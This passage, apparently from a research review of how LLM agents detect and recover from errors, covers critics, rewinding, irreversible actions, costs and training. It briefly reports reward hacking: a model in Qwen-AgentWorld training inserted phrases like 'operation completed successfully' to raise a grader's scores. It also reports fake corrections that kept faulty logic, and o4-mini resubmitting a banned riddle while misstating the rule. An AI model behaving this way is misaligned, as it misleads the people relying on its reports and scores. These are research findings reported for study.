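In every case where an interruption turned a success into a failure, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer at once, but the critic interrupted. The agent then began searching, which triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

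The critic's accuracy made little difference. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the agent answered 51.0% of questions correctly when the critic triggered the interruptions and 49.0% when the system interrupted equally often at random. Interrupting only after step 5 gave 53.0%, but the agent scored 57.0% with no interruptions.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gain from perfect detection on HotpotQA by counting only interruptions of runs that would otherwise fail. With $d=1$ and $f=0$, the gain is $e\,r$. It was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, which implies repair rates of about 18%, 16% and 11%. Running the task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. A fresh attempt therefore rescued more failures than an interruption did, but using this approach would require a way to pick the better result without knowing the answer.

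The standard warning in these interruptions didn't identify what was wrong. When the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation instead, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. A failed prediction would give the agent more concrete information, which might raise $r$ and lower $b$, but the experiment didn't test this.

#### A trial run before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues propose running about 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruptions before switching them on for real use. The developer counts how many failures turn into successes and how many successes turn into failures. Those shares estimate $dr$ and $fb$, and interruption pays only if

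$$e > \frac{fb}{dr + fb}.$$

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the interruptions turned about 12% of Qwen's failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, interruptions raise the overall success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of its tasks. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the expected result was a gain.

On the pilot tasks themselves, this condition gives the same verdict as comparing the two success rates. A pilot is useful if it predicts results on other tasks, and this one got the direction of the effect right but overestimated its size. Undoing actions gained 4.7 points in the pilot and between 1.1 and 2.1 points on the full 202 tasks. With a success rate near 11%, only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded in each run, so the 56% figure rests on very few cases. A pilot of this size could reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but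 could not establish whether a check gains three points.

The separate rescue and disruption rates also call for some caution. In the paper's appendix, GLM has 58 rescued tasks and 13 disrupted ones across HotpotQA and GAIA combined. That would be a clear gain, but the main results show no gain for GLM on either benchmark.

#### The same risk can call for opposite responses

An alarm based only on the chance of failure doesn't account for whether anything can be done to prevent it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Calibration Is Not Control* by replaying ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and trying three options from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the probabilities can't separate these cases, because it changes the numbers without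 changing their order.

The researchers then trained one controller to predict failure and another, otherwise identical, to predict the value of handing over. The first controller's choices fell short of the best option by an average of 0.51 and the second's by 0.09, on a scale where quitting is worth 0. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

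Calling a stronger model is a much better repair than most agents have available. The advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks where the same model rechecked its own answer.

### Making the same mistake after being told

When a tool returns an explicit error message, the agent doesn't have to detect the error, but it still has to choose a response. It should retry after a dropped connection, correct the command if a required value is missing, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that models often choose wrongly. When the tool's reply contained a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time, and one never did.

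The researchers then repeated the error in a new user message, with a sentence stating the right kind of response, and kept the failed call in the conversation. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which also includes silent data corruption. Because the added sentence supplied the diagnosis, the gain mostly shows that models can act on a diagnosis they are given. When the researchers deleted the failed call, Llama models had severe trouble stopping if an error couldn't be fixed.

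#### Writing new trick questions

*Illusions of reflection* tested whether models could fix their mistakes on a task with many possible answers. Eight models had to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

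The prompt described each model as an expert in designing such tests. Every question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the model was not allowed to copy published test items. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them rejected it. The model that wrote the questions then had to explain what was wrong with the failed ones and write advice for itself, which it read before trying again. In a comparison condition, it replaced the failed questions without this reflection.

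In half the sessions the models had to invent questions, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test. Only failed questions got a second attempt, so $f$ was zero and the repair rate can be calculated directly from the scores.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after the second attempt | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
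| Finding existing ones | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 27% |

Searching probably helps because the model can pick a question that already works instead of inventing one that meets every requirement at once. These figures average over all the experimental conditions, including plain replacement. Replacement did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Only the third, a full explanation of the error, did better overall, by roughly one question.

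Of the 567 second attempts that also failed, 484 (85.36%) produced a question with the same kind of fault as before. A few faults were very common, so drawing the new faults at random from those that occurred would have produced a match 74.69% of the time. The observed rate is about 11 points higher, a statistically significant difference, so the model repeated its earlier fault more often than chance would predict, even though the method was meant to steer it away from that fault.

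One model, o4-mini, proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake. Its reasoning mentioned the ban on copying but wrongly asserted that the riddle wasn't part of the test. On the second attempt, it justified the choice and submitted the riddle again, still without properly checking it against the ban.

#### Corrections in name only

In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave maths and science problems to Qwen3 8B, a model that often works through several solutions before it settles on an answer. When the model had made an error early in a long chain of reasoning, they inserted a prompt that pointed to the error.

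While the model was on its first solution, it corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic, which the researchers call a fake correction. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving under 5% for real corrections. A household agent would be making a fake correction if it wrote "I need to be at the fridge" and then tried again to cool the lettuce from the countertop.

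The researchers also corrected errors by hand. When they fixed only a later error, the original one kept causing new errors, while fixing the original slowed the spread. A mismatch between the predicted and actual results may appear at one of the later errors, so an agent that fixes only the failed command can leave the original error in place.

This favours catching errors early, before the model has built much on them. It may also support Reflexion's fresh start, which removes the old reasoning from the context. But these results come from one small model reasoning on its own, whereas an agent that makes a fake correction will often get another "Nothing happens" from its environment.

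### Undoing the action

Better reasoning can't repair a run if the action has changed the world in a way that can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which software can restore only in part. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there even if the agent notices the mistake immediately.

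Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, published a method in October 2026 that lets an agent rewind. They call it ReTRAIL, and it works as follows:

1. The agent acts as usual, in an environment that can return to earlier states.
2. If the agent judges that its current path is unlikely to succeed, it chooses an earlier state.
3. It writes a short reflection on what the abandoned path revealed.
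4. The system restores that state and cuts the agent's history back to match, but keeps the reflection.
5. The agent continues from there.

Unlike Reflexion, rewinding keeps the good part of the attempt. The table shows success rates within a single attempt, first without rewinding and then with it. All the agents use Qwen3 4B, and GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Agent | Minesweeper | Sokoban | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
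|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.0% → 6.5% | 7.0% → 6.8% | 40.0% → 41.0% | 10.2% → 9.4% |
| Trained with GRPO | 54.6% → 51.6% | 70.3% → 68.9% | 91.3% → 90.8% | 48.9% → 47.5% |
| ReTRAIL | 58.8% → 63.5% | 76.6% → 87.5% | 92.7% → 94.0% | 56.7% → 62.0% |
| ReTRAIL, up to three attempts | 95.3% | 93.7% | 98.5% | 71.2% |

Agents that hadn't trained with the option to rewind gained little from it and sometimes did worse. ReTRAIL's agent had learned when to go back and what to record, and it gained most in Sokoban, where ordinary play can't undo a bad push.

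Part of the jump to 95.3% in Minesweeper comes from playing an easier game. With several attempts, the agent can hit a mine, rewind, and continue knowing where the mine is. An ordinary player who hits a mine learns its location too late to use it.

The written reflections helped most when the agent had several attempts. When it kept the raw record of the abandoned path instead, its three-attempt score fell to 69.7% in Minesweeper and 87.2% in Sokoban. Written lessons showed no such advantage in the code-repair experiment, perhaps because GPT-5.4 mini, the model used there, handles long records better than the 4-billion-parameter model that played the games.

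#### What to keep after going back

Rewinding makes some of the agent's memories false. If the system returns to a point before the agent picked up the lettuce, it must discard "I am holding the lettuce", but "the lettuce was on countertop 2" is still useful. The memory in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores facts about the environment, past milestones and the reason for the last failure, but not the agent's current situation. A reviewer decides when to rewind, and a selector looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle.

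On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, which had no extra training for this, ReAct solved 67.89% of tasks. Reflection without rewinding solved 70.48%, rewinding without reflection 69.37%, and the two together 76.75%. Rewinding undoes the changes a mistake made to the environment, and reflection helps the agent avoid repeating it. The gain from combining them depended on the reviewer's timing. When the reviewer followed a fixed schedule instead of adjusting its timing, the full system solved only 69.00%, slightly less than with either part alone.

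*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewinding with other strategies on 82 long software-engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. Rewinding had the highest final success rate with both models. Restarting with lessons from earlier attempts did better than continuing to repair from the current state, which stopped improving earliest.

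Such a system could use a failed prediction to decide when to rewind and roughly how far, since each prediction is about a particular step. None of these three systems uses failed predictions.

### When an action can't be undone

AgentRewind can restore files in the agent's workspace but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

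According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent can restore something exactly only if someone recorded the full earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email sent to the wrong person fails the last condition once that person reads it, even if the agent can delete the message. Restoring a file can also cause new damage. In the paper's tests, putting back an old copy erased another person's later edits.

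If the agent can't exactly restore the earlier state, it may be able to compensate, for example by refunding a payment, though a refund doesn't make up for the customer's lost time. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares a compensating action for each step while it builds the workflow, then runs those actions in reverse order after a failure.

If neither is possible, $r$ is zero for any check that comes after the action, including both reflection and prediction checks, since both need the real result. Both can still prevent further harm. For example, a timeout doesn't prove that an operation failed, as Woo and colleagues point out, so the agent should look for the order before placing it again.

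Preventing the first mistake requires a check before the action, such as lookahead, plan critique or a person's approval. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo, and their system requires approval before calls to tools in the three hardest-to-undo classes. On 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, it would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. The class labels are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed with only 75, and put most of the other tools in a harder-to-undo class.

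Checking only before irreversible actions also reduces the damage from false alarms. In WebShop, an agent that checks every step risks a false alarm at each one. An agent that checks only before buying risks just one per attempt, or a few if it rejects a product and keeps shopping. A false alarm before buying makes the agent shop longer, while a missed error ends the attempt with a wrong purchase.

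## What each check costs in tokens, time and attempts

A Reflexion agent uses no extra tokens, time or attempts on a task it solves on the first trial. When it fails, it writes a critique and then runs a whole new trial. A single prediction takes far fewer tokens and much less time, but the agent makes one at every step of every run, including runs that would have succeeded without it. Which approach uses less overall therefore depends on how often the agent fails.

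No study reports token counts for Reflexion and a prediction check on the same tasks, so the comparison has to start from a calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose a trial lasts 30 steps and the agent writes a 40-token prediction at each one. (A token is a short piece of text, often a single word.) Writing the predictions takes 1,200 tokens. But the model rereads its history at every step, so if the agent keeps all its predictions, it reads the first one 29 more times, the second 28 more times, and so on. That adds

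$$40 \times (29 + 28 + \cdots + 1) = 17{,}400 \text{ tokens.}$$

Comparing this with Reflexion takes a few more assumptions:

- The instructions and worked example at the start of the prompt take 1,000 tokens.
- Each step adds 100 tokens to the history, half written by the agent and half returned by the environment. *Agent-Omit* (2026) measured a similar split on WebShop, where thoughts and actions made up 48% of the tokens and observations 52%.
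- Writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, as in the GPT-4.1 prices that Wang and colleagues used.
- The critique is 100 tokens long, and the Reflexion agent gets one retry.
- Every trial runs for all 30 steps, and the agent finds out for free whether it failed.

Without any check, a trial reads 73,500 tokens and writes 1,500, which together cost as much as reading 79,500. Predictions add the equivalent of 22,200, or 28%. A critique followed by a new trial costs 86,900, of which the critique accounts for only 7,400. If $c_p$ is the cost of the predictions in one trial and $c_r$ is the cost of a critique and a new trial, the two approaches cost the same when the first trial fails at a rate of

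$$e^* = \frac{c_p}{c_r} = \frac{22{,}200}{86{,}900} \approx 26\%.$$

Below that rate Reflexion is cheaper, and above it the prediction check is.

The break-even rate depends on trial length. Successful trials usually end early. If they take 15 steps and failed ones take 30, the break-even rate is 35% when the second trial always succeeds and 9% when it always fails.

#### Prompt caching favours Reflexion

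When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation for that text, which is called caching. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), the reused text costs roughly a tenth of the standard price. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut the bill by 41% to 80% across more than 500 web research sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

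If each token in the worked example costs full price the first time the model reads it in a trial and a tenth of that afterwards, an ordinary trial costs 79% less. The predictions cost only 66% less, because the discount doesn't apply to tokens the model writes. The break-even rate therefore rises from 26% to 42%.

The design of the check matters even more than caching:

| How the agent makes its predictions | Break-even failure rate without caching | With caching |
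|---|---|---|
| In the same model call as the action, keeping all of them | 26% | 42% |
| In the same call, keeping only the latest | 7% | 40% |
| In a separate call, keeping only the latest | 91% | 73% |
| In a separate call, with another call to compare the result | Above 100% | Above 100% |

A rate above 100% means the check uses more resources than Reflexion even if every first trial fails. Ge and colleagues describe an algorithm with separate steps of this kind.

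Separate calls use many tokens because each one rereads the history. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measured this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. Asking the model a follow-up question about its proposed action meant reading about 7,600 extra tokens per step with a Gemma model and 8,900 with a Qwen model, roughly as many as the agent's own step. With the history cached, the question added fewer than 40 new tokens. If cached tokens were billed at a tenth of the usual price, the history would still cost as much as 750 to 900 ordinary tokens per step.

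Deleting old predictions cuts costs a lot without caching but hardly at all with it, because the provider has to process the text after each deletion again at full price. Deletion may also lower the success rate, since PreAct solved slightly fewer household tasks when it kept only its latest prediction.

Trimming can still save money when it removes a lot of text. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), a second model deleted unneeded text from the agent's history. This cut the agent's own bill to 65–82% of the original, including cache discounts, but running the second model added 5–15%.

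#### The cost of each rescued task

A cheap check is a waste of money if it rescues nothing. Suppose the prediction check rescues a share $q$ of the tasks that would otherwise fail and Reflexion rescues a share $r$. The cost per rescued task is then $c_p/(eq)$ for predictions and $c_r/r$ for Reflexion, where $e$ is the failure rate. The two are equal when

$$e = \frac{c_p}{c_r} \cdot \frac{r}{q}.$$

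If both rescue the same share, the break-even rates in the table still apply. If Reflexion rescues twice as many, they double.

Fu and colleagues' results with GPT-4 on household tasks fall near the boundary. The basic agent failed 32% of the tasks, and PreAct and Reflexion each raised the number of successes by five. With the costs assumed here and all predictions kept, the prediction check would be cheaper than Reflexion without caching but more expensive with it. But PreAct's real predictions probably run well over 40 tokens, because they list several outcomes and a response to each.

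### Measured bills and running times

The clearest published cost figures are for PreFlect, which criticises plans before the agent executes them. Wang and colleagues report that running GAIA's 165 questions on GPT-4.1 cost $46.31 with the basic agent and $54.48 with PreFlect, or about five cents more per question. PreFlect solved 20 more questions, so each additional success cost about 41 cents, compared with an average of 61 cents for each of the basic agent's successes.

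PreFlect adds little overhead partly because it checks plans instead of individual actions. In a run of up to 20 steps, the agent has to update its plan only twice, by steps 6 and 12, though it can request more updates.

Wang and colleagues' cost analysis doesn't show whether PreFlect is cheaper than Reflexion, because it gives no figure for Reflexion. They argue that retrospective methods are expensive because these methods rely on repeated trials, but they compare PreFlect only with the basic agent and two larger systems, HAL's generalist agent at $74.19 and HF-ODR at $109.88. Those two figures come from a public leaderboard, where the systems ran with different tools and limits. The HAL agent, for example, could take up to 200 steps.

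The bill also leaves out the cost of building PreFlect's list of errors, which took 300 practice runs and another model to analyse them. If each practice run cost as much as a GAIA question, the runs alone would have cost about $84, more than the whole PreFlect bill. A developer pays for the list only once, and the researchers reused it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reviewing the work during a trial can also use many extra tokens. In Huang's pilot, the reflection checklist added 30% to 60% to the text the agents generated. With reflection, 25% of the Llama runs reached the length limit and were cut off, so some answers were lost.

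#### Time per step, and what five trials buy

Lu and colleagues measured time instead of tokens. Their agent predicts the results of up to eight actions before choosing one. With Gemma 4 26B on two graphics processors, it took 6.72 seconds per step and ReAct took 0.51, so a full 30-step trial would last about 202 seconds instead of 15. This 13-fold difference is about what the number of model calls would suggest. A step with eight candidate actions takes around 13 calls: two to propose the actions, eight to predict their results, and one each to score them, choose one and review the outcome.

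At those speeds, ReAct could make five attempts in well under half the time that Lu and colleagues' agent needs for one. The table shows each agent's results with one trial and with five. A task counts as solved if any trial succeeded.

| Model and tasks | ReAct, one trial | ReAct, five trials | Lu and colleagues, one trial | Lu and colleagues, five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld | 20.1% | 24.6% | 65.7% | 84.3% |
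| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 14.9% | 24.6% | 28.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ALFWorld | 38.8% | 48.5% | 64.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B, ScienceWorld | 31.1% | 36.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ScienceWorld | 34.4% | 52.2% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ScienceWorld | 52.2% | 62.2% | 56.7% | 66.7% |

On ALFWorld, one trial of the slower agent beat five trials of ReAct with every model. Repeating a prompt doesn't help if it never produces a command the task requires, however quick each attempt is. On ScienceWorld, five ReAct trials beat one trial of the slower agent with two of the three models. With Qwen, they solved 52.2% of the tasks, compared with 32.2%. Lu and colleagues timed only Gemma, so the time saved with other models is uncertain.

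Much of the extra time may also be unnecessary. With Gemma, the agent solved 82.1% of ALFWorld tasks in five trials when it imagined only one action per step, almost as many as when it imagined eight. That version makes seven fewer predictions per step, but the paper doesn't report how long each step takes.

Five trials help a user only if something identifies the successful one. A benchmark does that automatically, but in a real shop the agent would have bought several products before anyone checked them.

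### Why plain retries are the right comparison

Suppose an agent learns nothing from its failures and each attempt independently succeeds with probability $s$. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-s)^N.$$

An agent that succeeds half the time would solve 97% of its tasks within five attempts. The benefit of a critique is therefore only the tasks it adds beyond those that plain retries would have solved for the same money.

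Researchers have to measure plain retries, because the formula can be far off. It predicts that ReAct with Gemma would rise from 20.1% to 67% on ALFWorld in five trials, but it reached 24.6%. Failures tend to repeat because some tasks are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible.

In the worked example, a trial with a critique uses only 9% more tokens than a plain retry, so on long tasks the number of trials is a reasonable proxy for token use. On short tasks, such as writing a single function, the critique can be as long as the answer, so two methods given the same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens.

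#### Early results from programming

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones. In the repair condition, a model wrote several programs, ran them against tests, explained any failure and produced a repaired version. In the other condition, an agent wrote the same total number of programs, all from scratch.

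With GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of coding challenges, whether repairing programs beat writing new ones depended on how the budget was split between first drafts and repairs. Writing ten programs and repairing each once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of writing 20 new programs, while writing two and repairing each ten times gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 new ones. Starting with more varied programs makes it more likely that at least one is close enough to fix. The overall trends were the same when the budget was measured in tokens.

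The quality of the explanation also limited the gain. When people rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. So a critique can help much more than a fresh attempt, although GPT-4's own critiques often didn't help that much.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reported the prices of running several agents with GPT-4 on the 164 HumanEval problems. The simplest baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. A second baseline, called warming, also raised the model's randomness with each attempt. The agents also included LATS, which is more elaborate and searches a tree of possible solutions.

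| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Plain retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

On HumanEval, Reflexion cost 55% more than plain retries and did no better, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much as plain retries. HumanEval's programming problems are short and GPT-4 could already solve most of them, so Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection would help on harder ones.

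#### Newer evidence: fewer attempts, but more tokens in each

On harder coding tasks, reflection can save at least as much time as it takes. *DecompGym* gave each agent up to ten attempts and recorded all the resources used, including those for the calls that diagnosed failures. Agents with reflection needed 176 retries in total, compared with 281 for agents that started afresh. However, each retry with reflection used more text because it included the previous program and the diagnosis.

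With Claude Sonnet 5, reflection raised the average from 105,100 to 133,300 tokens per problem but cut the agent's working time from 121 to 108 seconds. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it increased tokens by 2% and cut time by 14%. With GPT-6 Luna, it increased tokens by 27% and time by 7%, and the agent solved 80 problems instead of 77. Reflection increased token use for nine of the 11 models with comparable counts, and the other two never needed a retry. These figures include all the tokens and time each approach used, but neither approach predicts results before acting.

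Bai and colleagues matched the number of trials and steps, but not tokens. Their reruns on ALFWorld suggest that critiques reduce the number of attempts needed, even when they hardly change the final score. GPT-4o mini reached its final success rate by the third trial with critiques, but was still slightly below that rate after six trials without them. For a developer who can run only two or three trials, the case for Reflexion is therefore stronger than the final scores suggest.

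A likely reason is that plain retries waste attempts by repeating earlier ones exactly. Bai and colleagues tested this by hiding the critiques before randomly chosen retries. In ALFWorld, the agent repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of retries without critiques and 10.9% of retries with them. None of the 304 exact repeats in the experiment succeeded.

Their own method, VEX², has the model list possible strategies after a failure and divide the remaining trials among them. In one shopping task, the agent had chosen the right shade of foundation but the purchase still failed. With five trials left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options and none to repeating the purchase. The next trial succeeded. Across three models, VEX² beat plain retries by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and by 8 to 17 points on WebShop. For GLM-4.7-FlashX, the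 gains were small enough to be due to chance.

### ReflexGrad's comparison on ALFWorld

In *ReflexGrad*, Kadu and Krishnan (2026) report a comparison on ALFWorld that they call compute-matched. In their method, first posted in November 2025, the agent reflects on its actions during a trial. A model scores each action from 0 to 10 for progress. The agent normally makes small changes to its written instructions every three steps. After five low scores in a row, it instead diagnoses what went wrong, writes a new plan and follows it for five steps without further changes.

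All results below use Qwen3 8B. The figures for ReAct and ReflAct come from Kim and colleagues, and Kadu and Krishnan ran the other methods. In Self-Refine, the agent criticises and revises each choice of action. Tree of Thoughts compares three possible actions per step, and this version of LATS also simulates two steps ahead.

| Method | Worked example in the prompt | Model calls per task | Success rate |
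|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Yes | About 10 | 65.7% |
| Self-Refine | Yes | About 55 | 68.7% |
| Tree of Thoughts | Yes | About 100 | 69.7% |
| LATS | Yes | About 140 | 72.7% |
| ReflexGrad | No | About 100 | 75.4% |
| ReflAct | Yes | About 10 | 80.6% |

ReflexGrad beat LATS with fewer calls and no worked example, but only ReflexGrad and Tree of Thoughts used similar amounts of computation. The number of calls in the table varies by a factor of 14, and the most successful method is one of the two that use the fewest. ReflAct needs no extra calls because it only changes the instruction for the agent's thought. A developer who can write one good example would do better to try ReflAct first.

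Kadu and Krishnan also calculated, for GPT-5, how many extra calls each version needed per percentage point gained over an agent with no check. ReflexGrad needed 1.4, the small changes alone 1.7, and diagnosis alone 3.7. They label the diagnosis-only version "Reflexion-only", but it had a single trial, so its figure doesn't show how many extra calls ordinary Reflexion needs per point.

Raising the step limit also brought diminishing returns. Going from 5 steps to 10 added about 25 calls and 20.1 points, while going from 15 to 20 added another 25 calls but only 2.2 points.

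Counting calls is a rough measure, because scoring one action takes much less text than writing a plan. The comparison also lacks an agent that simply retries after failing. ReflexGrad makes roughly 100 calls on each task, enough for about ten ReAct attempts, but Kadu and Krishnan didn't test how many tasks ReAct would solve with that many attempts.

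## Can training build either habit into the model?

Most of the agents described so far were prompted to check themselves. A prompt can only draw on what the model already does, and the model may complete the check as a formality, as Qwen2.5 72B did with its reflection checklist. Training changes the model's default behaviour, so a check that fails when prompted may work once the model has been trained to do it. ReTRAIL's rewinding, for example, helped little until the agent had trained with it.

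### Learning to predict and learning to explain

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, first released in October 2025, trained the same models in both ways. They started from expert demonstrations, which record a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that an expert took there. Ordinary imitation learning trains the model to produce $a_i$ from $s_i$, but the demonstrations don't show what other actions would have done. The team therefore tried several alternative actions $a_i^j$ at each expert state and recorded the state $s_i^j$ that followed each one, which requires no rewards. They used these records for both kinds of training.

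- **Prediction training.** The model reads a state and an action and learns to produce the next state, by minimising $-\sum \log p(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual.
- **Explanation training.** The model first reads the expert's action, the alternatives and the result of each, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action is better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the action from the state alone, by minimising $-\sum \log p(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$, alongside the ordinary demonstrations.

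In one ALFWorld example, the agent has to put two books on a bed and is at a desk with three books. The expert takes book 3. In prediction training, the model learns that "examine drawer 1" returns "Nothing happens". In explanation training, the model writes that examining the desk or drawers reveals nothing useful, while taking a book makes progress.

Zhang and colleagues call the second method "self-reflection", but unlike in Reflexion, the researchers tell the model which action is right, so it doesn't review a failed trial or have to find a mistake. When the trained agent runs, it explains its choice before acting, which is closer to lookahead. The agent with prediction training doesn't have to state a prediction or compare one with the result. Both methods aim to improve the agent's first choice of action.

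The table shows scores after imitation alone, imitation with prediction training, and imitation with explanation training, in that order. All scores are success rates except those for SearchQA, which gives partial credit for answers.

| Environment | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 78.1 / 83.6 / 85.9 | 78.1 / 82.8 / 82.0 | 80.5 / 85.9 / 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 51.6 / 55.5 / 56.2 | 53.9 / 59.4 / 57.8 | 54.7 / 57.0 / 68.0 |
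| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 19.4 / 28.3 / 32.2 | 16.7 / 22.2 / 31.7 | 17.2 / 25.0 / 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 21.3 / 25.3 / 29.3 | 26.7 / 29.3 / 32.0 | 16.0 / 20.0 / 20.0 |
| Tau-bench, retail | 24.3 / 26.1 / 28.7 | 33.9 / 38.7 / 39.5 | 35.9 / 40.8 / 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions) | 38.0 / 39.0 / 38.6 | 39.9 / 40.8 / 42.0 | 41.0 / 44.3 / 41.8 |
| WebShop | 41.8 / 60.2 / 52.7 | 51.6 / 56.2 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 58.6 / 58.2 |
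| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 6.1 / 8.5 / 7.3 | 4.2 / 7.3 / 6.1 | 4.9 / 8.5 / 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in all 24 comparisons. Explanation training scored higher in 13, prediction training scored higher in 9, and the two tied in 2. The average gain over imitation is 6.5 points for explanations and 5.0 for predictions, but nearly nine tenths of that difference comes from TravelPlanner and one ScienceWorld result. On TravelPlanner, explanation training solved between 7 and 17 more of the 180 tasks than prediction training. An itinerary has to satisfy a budget and several other constraints at once, and the explanations state them explicitly.

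Zhang and colleagues suggest that prediction training works best where the environment responds consistently, as in WebShop. The 3B model's results there fit this, since it scored 7.5 points higher with prediction training than with explanation training, but Qwen scored 6 points higher with explanation training. Most of the other differences are too small to support a rule about which method suits which task.

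The methods also used different amounts of data. On WebShop, the model trained on 122,954 predictions and 6,235 explanations. Prediction training kept improving with more alternative actions per state, while explanation training worked best with two to four, partly because a longer list sometimes included another good action.

The choice between explanation training and prediction training mattered less after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. On ALFWorld, models that began with explanation training finished 0.8 to 1.5 points ahead of those that began with prediction training, but on WebShop they finished 1.6 to 2.4 points behind. Both groups finished well ahead of models that began with imitation alone.

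#### A prompt that helps one model can ruin another

The same experiments show that prompting that helps an untrained model can hurt a trained one. Zhang and colleagues forced Llama 3.1 8B to reason at greater length before acting, both before and after imitation training on demonstrations that contained no such reasoning. On ALFWorld, the untrained model's success rate rose from 25.0% to 28.4%, but the imitation-trained model's fell from 80.5% to 25.8%. On WebShop, the imitation-trained model's success rate fell from 47.3% to zero.

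Training on explanations seems to help only when they are based on real results. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the results of alternative actions, training on those explanations lowered success to 74.2% on ALFWorld and 25.0% on WebShop.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: training a model to be the environment

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, a June 2026 report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, takes prediction training much further. The team trained models to predict the responses of seven kinds of environment, including search engines, command lines, code repositories and Android phones. The models learned first from recorded actions and responses, then from examples with reasoning before each prediction, and finally through reinforcement learning that rewards faithful predictions.

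In that last stage, a language model scored each prediction against the real reply. The model in training learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions because they raised its scores. As one of several remedies, the team based a tenth of the reward on checks by ordinary code, which such phrases can't influence.

To test whether this training helps an agent, the team applied only the reinforcement-learning stage to a 35-billion-parameter model. In each exercise, the model predicted a single reply, with no tools and no task to complete. The team then ran the model as an agent without further training.

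| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts online, scored by item) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
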